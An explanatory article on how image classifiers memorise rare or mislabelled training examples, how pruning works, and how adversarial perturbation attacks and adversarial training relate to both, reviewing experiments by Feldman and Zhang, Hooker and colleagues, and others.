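# Memorisation of rare training examples, network pruning and adversarial vulnerability

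## What memorisation, pruning and adversarial examples are

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program feeds it labelled examples, computes a number (the loss) that grows as the answers get worse, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most of what the network learns is patterns that many examples share, but some of it is specific to single examples, which is called memorisation. Pruning deletes weights from a network, usually to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Researchers disagree about how the three are related, and in particular about whether pruning makes a network easier or harder to fool.

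Suppose an image classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including dogs and cats. Its training set has a few thousand photographs of dogs. Nearly all of the dogs have fur, visible legs and a face turned roughly towards the camera. One photograph, correctly labelled "dog", shows a hairless dog in a knitted jumper, asleep in a sink and seen from above.

### Memorising a single photograph

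After training, the classifier very likely labels the sink photograph correctly. It may have learned enough about muzzles and ears from the other dogs to recognise this one, or it may answer "dog" only because this exact photograph, with this label, was in the training set. To find out which, one can retrain the classifier without the photograph and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the network had memorised the label. The memorisation score measures the size of the change.

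*Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between learning the details of an example and learning a common pattern, and notes that many papers use "memorisation" loosely to mean fitting. But a classifier can fit every photograph in its training set and still have memorised only some of them, because it would have classified the rest correctly without training on them.

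The sink dog is a rare example, meaning a correctly labelled one that is unlike most of its class. This is different from belonging to a rare class, since the training set has plenty of dogs, and from label noise, where the given label is wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a lobster against a cluttered background to illustrate a rare example and a crab labelled "lobster" to illustrate label noise. The network can only give the crab the label "lobster" by memorising that example, as *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) observes of wrong labels in general.

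Both kinds are hard to learn, so a method that looks only for difficulty will mix them up. Memorising the hairless dog may help the network recognise another one in the test set, whereas memorising the crab has no such benefit. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that a network which has not memorised the unusual training images can hardly predict the unusual test images.

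### How pruning works

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) defines pruning with a mask. Pruning turns a network with weights W into one with weights M ⊙ W′, where the mask M is a list containing a 0 or 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A 0 in the mask permanently switches off the corresponding weight. The prime on W′ indicates that the remaining weights may also change.

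Suppose the dog classifier has a million weights. After ordinary training, the pruning program gives each weight a score that estimates how much the network depends on it, then sets the 200,000 lowest-scoring weights to zero and keeps them there. Accuracy usually drops, so the program trains the remaining 800,000 weights further, which is called fine-tuning. It then scores the remaining weights and prunes again. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) is 20% after one round, 36% after two and about 89% after ten. Nearly every method in Blalock and colleagues' survey of 81 papers derives from this procedure.

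One-shot pruning makes the whole cut at once. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) prunes in rounds instead, because a single large cut may reduce accuracy more. Some methods prune during training or before it. Fine-tuning usually continues from the weights left after pruning, but some researchers first reset those weights to their values from earlier in training, and others reset them to random values.

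Pruning methods differ most in how they score weights. Classic magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they affect the loss least. This assumption can fail when signals differ in size. A weight of 0.01 that multiplies a signal of 100 adds 1 to the next sum, while a weight of 0.5 that multiplies a signal of 0.1 adds only 0.05, yet magnitude pruning would delete the 0.01 first. Some scores therefore combine the size of the weight with the size of the signal. Others estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were removed, which is roughly what "saliency" and "sensitivity" mean in this field, though *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) says the categories have no rigid boundaries. Others learn an importance value for each weight through training. Any of these scores can rank weights within each layer separately, so that all layers lose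 the same share, or across the whole network, so that one layer may lose far more than another.

Pruning methods also differ in what they delete. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network and leaves its shape unchanged. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, layers or filters (the small pattern detectors that an image network slides across a picture). According to *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), structured pruning yields a smaller network that runs faster on any machine, while unstructured pruning preserves performance better at the same sparsity but needs special hardware to save much time. Two networks at 50% sparsity can therefore be quite different, and readers can't tell from the sparsity figure alone which kind a researcher attacked.

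Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their size, without using any photographs, so it removes the sink dog's memorised label only if that label happens to depend on small weights. Fine-tuning then normally uses the original training set, including the sink dog, so the network can memorise again whatever pruning had erased.

Example removal changes the training data rather than the network. The researcher deletes the sink photograph from the training set and trains a network that has never seen it, with all its weights in place. Some papers call this "data pruning", an unfortunate name because the network stays the same size. Li and colleagues discuss a case in which researchers removed the outlying training examples most exposed to privacy attacks.

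### Attacks and how to count them

An attacker who could change a photograph without limit could replace a dog with a cat, so every study of adversarial examples caps the size of the change. This cap is called the attack budget and is usually written ε. For small colour photographs it is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may move each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8. To a person, the altered sink dog looks much like the original. A cap on each value is called an ℓ∞ budget. Other studies use an ℓ2 budget, which caps the overall length of the change, and numbers under the two kinds of budget are not comparable.

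Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a single weighted sum to show why such small changes can matter. Let x be the photograph, w the weights and η the change. The sum moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. The attacker increases the sum most by changing each value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours has 3,072 values. If each weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255, changing one value raises the sum by only about 0.0016, but changing all of them raises it by about 4.8.

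A deep network is more complicated than one sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph (how the loss responds to each colour value) and takes one full-sized step uphill:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast and does not try to find the best possible change.

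Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several small steps where FGSM takes one large one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point inside the budget, take a small step in a direction that increases the loss, recompute the gradient and step again. In their training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8. Seven steps in the same direction could move a pixel value up to 14 from its starting point, so after each step the attack moves any value outside the budget back to the limit. This correction is called projection. Where the loss curves sharply, PGD can find adversarial examples that FGSM misses.

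*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because its gradients are misleading. An image counts as robust only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

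Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly under a given attack and budget. Suppose it labels 92 of 100 test photographs correctly without an attack. Two attacks each leave 60 correct, but they succeed on partly different photographs, and only 51 stay correct under both. Robust accuracy is then 60% under either attack alone and 51% under the pair. A stronger attack might lower it further, so a measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true one. Each measurement also applies to only one budget, and Piras and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of budgets.

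Adversarial training is the standard defence. During training, the program attacks each photograph with the weights as they currently stand, keeps the original label, and updates the weights on the altered version. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem inside a problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the attacker's change and y for the correct label. The inner part searches for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part searches for weights that keep even that loss small. For the sink dog, ordinary training requires the answer "dog" at only one point, while adversarial training requires it throughout a box that extends 8 levels either way in each of 3,072 directions.

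All of this assumes an attacker who chooses the changes. Blur, camera noise and bad weather also make classifiers fail, but nobody chooses them for that purpose. If random noise pushes each value in the weighted sum up or down by ε regardless of the weights, the pushes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.09, compared with 4.8 under attack. Resistance to blur is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) distinguishes resistance to attack from resistance to such corruptions, which it calls corruption robustness, but its overview table lists simple occlusions (covering part of the picture) among the attack methods. Some papers use "adversarial" even more loosely, for unaltered photographs that are merely hard to classify. By that usage, the sink dog is an adversarial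 example for any classifier that has not memorised it.

### Two arguments that point in opposite directions

Every possible photograph can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's label switches from one class to another. If the sink dog sits among photographs that the classifier labels as cats, the network has to bend its boundary into a small pocket around that point to label it "dog". The boundary is then close to the point in every direction, so an attacker can push the dog out of the pocket, or a neighbouring cat into it, with a change well within the budget.

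If the pocket depends on weights that do little else, those weights score low and pruning removes them early. The pocket then closes and the boundary becomes smoother, so the neighbouring cats end up further from any place where the network's answer switches. But the network now calls the sink dog a cat. On this reasoning, pruning makes a network harder to fool, at least for the ordinary photographs.

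The smoothing argument holds only if pruning reduces memorisation and memorisation causes vulnerability. The first condition is open to doubt, because common pruning scores don't take the photographs into account and fine-tuning shows them to the network again. The surveys disagree about the second. Li and colleagues list weaker adversarial robustness among the costs of memorising unusual examples, while Wei and colleagues say that the risk of attack has no obvious relation to memorisation. A correlation would not show that memorisation causes vulnerability, because an odd photograph may lie near the boundary whether or not the network has memorised it. To test this, one would have to change what a network memorises, keep everything else the same, and then attack it.

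Pruning could also help for reasons unrelated to memorisation. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a study of networks that control simulated walking machines, argues that deleting weights limits how strongly a network can react to a change in its input.

The opposing argument starts from capacity, roughly how complicated a boundary a network can draw. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with dots of two colours that a straight line can separate. If each dot is surrounded by a square representing everything an attacker could turn it into, the straight line cuts through some of the squares, and a line that avoids them all has to wind between them. Resisting attack therefore takes a more complicated boundary than classifying the original dots correctly. Piras and colleagues argue that pruning makes a complicated boundary harder to keep because it leaves the network with fewer weights.

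This capacity argument assumes that pruning removes capacity the network was using, and that losing this capacity makes the network vulnerable. Large networks tend to have spare weights after training, so the first cuts may remove nothing that matters. The argument fits adversarially trained networks better than others, because they have a winding boundary that pruning could remove. A network trained on ordinary photographs did not need to learn such a boundary, so it is much less clear what pruning would take from it. Robust accuracy can also mislead, because a heavily pruned network misclassifies more unaltered photographs, which lowers its robust accuracy even if it has become no more sensitive to small changes.

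In the smoothing argument, the bends in a complicated boundary are pockets around single photographs, while in the capacity argument they keep the boundary away from all the photographs. A real network may well contain both kinds of bend. If so, early rounds of pruning could close pockets, and later rounds could straighten bends that the network needed.

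## Retraining experiments that measure memorisation of rare examples

Closing the pockets around memorised photographs would change little if networks memorised only a handful of them. So it matters how many examples an ordinarily trained network memorises, and whether this helps it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect that networks memorise a lot and benefit from it. A year later, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the same datasets.

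### Why memorising odd examples can raise test accuracy

Image and text classifiers commonly fit 95 to 100% of their training labels but get only 50 to 80% of test examples right. To fit that many labels, they have to fit outliers and wrong labels too. In classical learning theory, this is a mistake, because a well-tuned training procedure shouldn't make a network more complicated just to fit one unusual example.

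Feldman's explanation treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "dog" might include dogs on grass, dogs on sofas and, more rarely, hairless dogs. Subpopulations need not match categories that a person would name. A few are common and many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail. The theory assumes that the training procedure has no prior information about how common each subpopulation is, and that it can't reliably label a subpopulation without a training example from it. Many subpopulations then have exactly one example in the training set, which is called a singleton.

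Suppose n = 50,000 and the network fails to fit 5,000 singletons, each from a subpopulation that makes up 1/n of all photographs. If failing on a singleton means failing on its whole subpopulation, these failures lower test accuracy by 5,000/50,000, or 10 percentage points. If each subpopulation instead made up only 1/n² of all photographs, the same failures would lower accuracy by 0.0002 of a percentage point, so memorising those singletons would be pointless.

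A network can't tell from a single photograph which of these situations it comes from. Feldman considers a mixture in which half of all photographs come from subpopulations of frequency 1/n and half from subpopulations of frequency 1/n². A training set of 50,000 would then contain roughly 9,200 singletons (photographs that are the only example of their subpopulation) that are worth memorising and 25,000 that are not. The network has to memorise all 34,200 to get the benefit of the 9,200.

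Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so:

expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons not fitted)

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the possible frequencies. The factor α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n draws. So τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once. The 10-point illustration used τ₁ = 1/n.

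For a more realistic tail, Feldman uses the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a network that guesses on the singletons still gets one in ten right, so it loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. This adds to an error of about 15% that no method could avoid, because some subpopulations never appear in training.

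The theorem also covers label noise. If the given label of a singleton is more likely to be right than any other label, it is still best to fit it, though fitting it helps less as that margin shrinks. A crab labelled "lobster" may therefore be worth memorising if nothing else in the training set looks like it. But if the training set has many correctly labelled crabs, the network can infer the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

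The theory requires that fitting a training photograph changes the network's answers on similar ones, so fitting the sink dog has to change its answers on other hairless dogs. This isn't guaranteed, because, as Feldman points out, one could alter any algorithm to get its exact training points wrong with practically no effect on test accuracy. He proves the link for nearest-neighbour methods when subpopulations form tight clusters, and for certain linear classifiers with very many inputs. For deep networks, he only argues that they share some properties with both.

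In 2017 Arpit and colleagues used various forms of regularisation (constraints that discourage complicated solutions) to make networks worse at fitting random labels, and test accuracy on true labels hardly fell. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, so they could still have memorised whatever rare examples they needed to. This seems right, since a network that can't memorise 50,000 random labels may still be able to memorise a few thousand unusual examples.

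Feldman names model compression, which includes pruning, as one way of limiting memorisation, and the theory implies that pruning would reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In a worked case with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations, limiting the memorisation score to 0.5 reduces accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points in a group with 50,000 training examples and by about 3.5 points in an otherwise identical group with 10,000.

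*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines tail examples by how atypical they are rather than by frequency alone. Each has an unusual pattern that doesn't align with the feature its class shares. The sink dog counts as a tail example under either definition.

### Measuring the score without millions of training runs

Feldman's paper also contains the formal definition of the memorisation score. Let S be the training set, S∖i the same set without example i, and h a network that the training procedure produces. For an example with photograph xᵢ and label yᵢ,

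mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, h trained on S∖i]

The probabilities are there because training is partly random: two runs on the same data start from different weights and end with different networks. The influence of training example i on a test example j has the same form, with the answer on the test photograph in place of the answer on the training photograph:

infl(i, j) = Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, h trained on S] − Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, h trained on S∖i]

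An example's memorisation score is its influence on itself. Feldman shows that the average score over a training set nearly equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24. This average can be calculated without retraining, but it doesn't show which examples the network memorised.

The obvious way to measure memorisation is to leave out one training example at a time and retrain the model. Estimating a probability with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so a standard deviation of 0.1 requires about 100 runs for each example left out. Doing this for 50,000 examples would take about five million runs.

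Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training each network on a random 70% of the training set. Each run leaves out the other 30%, so it contributes to the estimate for every example. After 4,000 runs, about 2,800 networks have been trained with the photo of the dog in the sink and about 1,200 without it. If 98% of the first group and 20% of the second classify it as a dog, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.78. The sampling error of such a score is at most about 0.02.

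They did 4,000 runs each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. One ImageNet run took about 50 hours on eight processors, so all 2,000 took about 100,000 hours.

The 70% subset size is a compromise, because larger subsets are closer to the full training set but leave fewer networks trained without a given example. The estimate also differs slightly from the original definition. If the sink dog has a near-duplicate in the training set, leaving out only the sink dog would change little, because the near-duplicate remains. With random subsets, about 30% of the networks trained without the sink dog also lack the near-duplicate, which raises the sink dog's score. Networks trained on less data also generalise less well (72.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-100,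 against about 76% with all the data), which makes the average score somewhat higher than it would be for the full set.

### What the retrained networks showed

About 32% of ImageNet training examples had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than average, though the comparison used only five training runs per setting. The memorised group also contained outliers and mislabelled examples, which probably contributed little, so its rare but correctly labelled examples may have contributed more than the group average suggests.

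More specifically, the theory predicts that a memorised training example should help with particular test examples from the same subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
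| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as expected if singletons matter. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

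The best evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang removed only the training images that appear in the pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images therefore helped almost exclusively with the few test images they resemble. If they had helped the network recognise their classes more generally, the loss would have spread over the rest of the test set.

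Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the photographs. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or shots from one session, and CIFAR-100 has many such pairs. A network that memorises one frame of a series and then recognises the next makes little use of the long tail of rare examples. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs mostly look alike but don't come from the same set of photographs. Other network designs gave similar lists of memorised examples and pairs.

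The experiments show that the mechanism exists, but the size of its total effect is less certain. The table excludes pairs with an influence below 0.15 because those estimates were too noisy to trust.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested the effect of preventing memorisation on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training images. When a training penalty stopped memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Classes with more images sometimes did better and sometimes did not. This agrees with Feldman's theory, but the experiment concerned rare classes rather than rare examples of common ones. A penalty strong enough to stop memorisation might also interfere with ordinary learning from few images.

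*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman in arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. If so, counting similar-looking pairs would miss part of the benefit of memorisation.

### Why retraining only the last layer fails

Since the full method needs thousands of complete training runs, Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the whole training set and kept everything except the last layer. The kept layers turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer turns the representation into a label. They then trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the training set. Training only the last layer reduced the training time by a factor of 720.

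Full retraining had found 18,099 examples with a score above 0.25, or 36% of the training set. The shortcut found 38.

The kept layers had already trained on every photograph and had learned to give the sink dog a representation close to those of other dogs. A new last layer trained without the sink dog will therefore still classify it as a dog, because the photograph still influences the layers below. The test accuracies support this explanation. The new last layers reached 75.8% when trained on only 70% of the examples, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, whereas complete networks trained on 70% of the examples reached 72.3%. The last layer had more than 200,000 weights, so it was not too small to memorise examples.

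Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. They did not trace it to particular neurons, though other researchers have tried to do so by deleting neurons. Their result is a reason to be careful with pruning experiments, because pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it without a rare example does not produce a network trained without that example. The remaining weights still come from training on it.

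### Cheaper substitutes for the score

A cheaper measure has to pick up traces that memorising leaves in a single training run. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used the curvature of the loss around each photograph, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the photograph changes. They nudge every colour value slightly up or down at random, recompute the gradient and take the squared length of the difference. They then average this over several random nudges and over all passes through the training data:

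Curv(x) = average of ‖∇ₓL(x + hv) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where v is the random pattern of ups and downs and h is the size of the nudge. (Li and colleagues, in their survey, write this measure as curvature with respect to the weights. Garg and colleagues' own formula varies the photograph.) An example in a narrow pocket of the decision boundary should have high curvature, because the loss changes abruptly nearby.

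Garg and colleagues compared curvature with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang had released. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was 0.82 for CIFAR-100 and 0.72 for ImageNet. Lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. Memorisation scores and curvatures are more unevenly spread, so their chance level is probably lower, but a cosine similarity of 0.82 is still not equivalent to a correlation of 0.82.

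A test with deliberately mislabelled examples is easier to interpret. Garg and colleagues gave between 1% and 10% of the examples a wrong label and trained the network until it had fitted them. They computed the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a higher curvature than a randomly chosen clean one. This chance was at least 99.9% on MNIST, 93 to 97% on CIFAR-10, and 84 to 91% on CIFAR-100. The lower figures in these ranges came from tests with more wrong labels.

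Curvature also revealed duplicate images with conflicting labels that Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed. Without weight decay (a common penalty on large weights), 36 of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100 belonged to such pairs, for example the same photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks stopped training before they had fitted these images completely, and that duplicates make scores from random subsets unreliable anyway. Some of the disagreement between the measures may therefore come from errors in Feldman and Zhang's scores.

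More recent substitutes rely on the order in which networks learn examples. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* reports that networks learn highly memorised examples late in training, and it adds up the size of the loss gradient with respect to each example over the whole run. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up the loss itself. Training already computes the loss, so this requires no extra computation, and they put the total computation at four orders of magnitude less than the retraining approach needs.

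*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) needs only a trained network. It adds random noise to the signals inside the network and records how much noise it takes before the network gives its usual answer no more than half of the time. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, examples with high memorisation scores reached this point with much less noise than typical examples.

Another way to reduce computation is to retrain for fewer examples. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) computes scores only for the hardest 5% of the training set, on the assumption that the rest hardly differ in memorisation. This may be good enough for comparing average memorisation across scientific fields, which is the paper's purpose. But it would miss most of the memorised examples in a dataset like CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang estimated that 36% of training examples score above 0.25.

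*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) notes that each of these measures has its own scale, so their raw numbers can't be compared. A measure that works on average may also fail for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that average curvature tracked how much an image generator had memorised overall, but a single image's curvature was a poor guide to how often the generator copied it. Copying an image is different from memorising a label, so this result doesn't refute the results on classifiers, but it is a reason to check them example by example.

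### Telling rare examples from wrong labels

The sink dog and the crab labelled "lobster" can both score close to 1, because networks trained without them give some other label and networks trained with them give the label in the training set. The formula compares the network's answer with the given label, not the true label, so a high score doesn't show whether the given label is correct. Feldman and Zhang found atypical but correct examples mixed with ambiguous and mislabelled ones among their high-scoring images. The substitute measures have the same problem, and Garg and colleagues report the same mixture among their high-curvature images.

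*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, says the two kinds are statistically indistinguishable at training time but affect test examples differently. High influence on a correctly labelled test image is therefore decent evidence that a memorised example is useful. Low influence is much weaker evidence that it is not useful, because the test set may not contain a similar image, such as another hairless dog.

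*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) instead follows each example through training, keeping a running count of how often the network's prediction disagrees with the given label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise spread evenly over the classes, this count separated wrong labels from clean ones at every stage, even after the network had fitted the noise. The method also models hard examples separately, whereas earlier methods only distinguished clean examples from noisy ones.

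Random label errors are the easy case, however, because most of them fall on ordinary photographs. A typical cat labelled "truck" conflicts with thousands of other cats in the dataset. Feldman remarks that the mislabelled examples in most benchmark datasets tend to be atypical. A blurred, half-hidden animal with the wrong label has few similar examples that conflict with it, so its training history may look much like the sink dog's.

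Li and colleagues describe further checks, which they attribute to Carlini and colleagues, for distinguishing valid rare examples from outliers. According to their survey, attacks reduce accuracy less on valid rare examples than on outliers, and separately trained networks give more similar predictions for them. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's own claim that memorising atypical examples weakens adversarial robustness, and with the smoothing argument, in which a memorised rare example sits in a small pocket and should be easy to attack. The checks may still help to clean a dataset, but a researcher who uses resistance to attack to decide which examples are rare can't then use the same examples to test whether rare ones resist attack.

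### What the scores leave open about attacks

Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation and influence only on unaltered photographs. A memorisation score of 1 doesn't show how much an attacker would have to alter the photograph to change the model's answer, because the score is the same whether the pocket in the decision boundary is narrow or wide. Similarly, a training example might leave the answer on a similar photograph of a cat unchanged but still bring the boundary much closer to it, which the influence score wouldn't show.

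Ren and colleagues' result is more relevant to adversarial vulnerability, because the model misclassified memorised examples at lower levels of noise. The researchers saw a similar trend when they added the noise to the photograph itself. But random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same size, and the result is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that memorising an example makes it more vulnerable.

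Curvature is a particularly risky way to choose memorised examples for a study of attacks. It measures how sharply the loss gradient changes near a photograph, and other researchers have trained networks to have low curvature as a defence against attacks. If a network were easily fooled on high-curvature examples, the reason might be their curvature rather than memorisation.

Feldman and Zhang compared the test accuracy of networks trained without the memorised examples with that of networks trained without an equal number of random examples. Running adversarial attacks on both groups would show whether training on the memorised examples makes a network easier to fool, with the size of the training set held equal. A difference could still come from the unusual photographs themselves rather than from memorising their labels, because removing the examples eliminates both.

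## Comparing pruned and unpruned networks example by example

Pruning can leave a network's overall accuracy almost unchanged and still change its answers on particular photographs. If pruning erased the memorised label of the sink dog, the network would lose accuracy only on the few test photographs that resemble it. Researchers find such changes by comparing the answers of pruned and unpruned networks one example at a time. On test images, this comparison shows which inputs the pruned network gets wrong, but not which training labels it has lost. Some researchers have therefore deliberately mislabelled some training examples and checked how well a pruned network still fits the wrong labels.

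### Test images whose usual label changes

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that the networks sorted by hair colour. They used magnitude pruning during training, gradually raising the sparsity to 30, 50, 70 or 90%. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity and compared groups rather than single networks, because even two unpruned networks disagree on some images when they start from different random weights.

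For each test image, they compared the most frequent label among the 30 unpruned networks with the most frequent label among the 30 pruned ones, and flagged the image if the two differed. They call a flagged image a pruning identified exemplar (PIE). The rule doesn't use the true label, so a flag may mean that a wrong answer became right, or that one wrong answer replaced another.

They also tested whether pruning affects some classes more than others. For each network, they subtracted the overall accuracy from the accuracy on each class, and then used a t-test to compare the pruned group with the unpruned one. A class counted as significantly affected if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. These are the results for ImageNet, where top-1 accuracy means the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct:

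| Sparsity | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% | 75.87% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | – | 68 | 170 | 372 | 637 |
| Flagged test images (of 50,000) | – | 1,819 | 2,193 | 3,073 | 5,136 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 68 classes at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of a real effect. The 637 at 90% are far more than chance would produce. Some of these classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. A small group of classes therefore dropped by more than the overall figure of about four points.

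Some images are also flagged by chance. Suppose 16 of the 30 unpruned networks call a photograph "crab" and 14 call it "lobster". If the pruned networks split 14 to 16, the rule flags the photograph, although pruning may have changed nothing. Hooker and colleagues also tried quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Storing the weights with 16 bits left accuracy at 76.65%, yet the rule flagged 2,019 images, probably mostly because of nearly even votes. If chance produced as many flags for the pruned networks, pruning itself accounts for roughly 3,000 of the 5,136 flags at 90% sparsity. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would give a better estimate of how many flags are due to chance.

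They conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than pruning, because their most aggressive version, which stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers, significantly affected only 119 classes. But these figures show no clear advantage for quantisation at equal accuracy. The 8-bit version had an accuracy of 76.46%. Pruning to 30% sparsity gave the same accuracy and significantly affected 68 classes.

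The flagged images are hard even for unpruned networks, which correctly classified 39.81% of the images flagged at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.20% of the rest. They correctly classified only 26.21% of the images flagged at 30% sparsity. Light pruning changed the usual answer mainly on images that unpruned networks already tended to get wrong, while heavier pruning also changed it on easier ones.

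### What the flagged images look like

To find out how the flagged images differ, 85 volunteers judged 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged, without knowing which were which. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the flagged images and 8.90% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59.15% of the flagged images and 39.53% of the others. The largest difference was that 43.55% of the flagged images required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with only 8.9% of the others. Poor image quality was about equally common in both groups.

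Hooker and colleagues interpret the results as damage to the long tail, but the study only partly supports this. A clear photograph of a fiddler crab may be typical of its class and still be hard to classify. A photograph of a canoe with a paddle in it has two defensible labels, and a network that switches from one to the other hasn't lost much. Cartoons, paintings and sculptures come closest to rare examples like the sink dog, and they made up 5.76% of the flagged images, compared with 3.43% of the others. The evidence from CelebA is more direct, since Hooker and colleagues report that the flagged portraits disproportionately have infrequent attributes.

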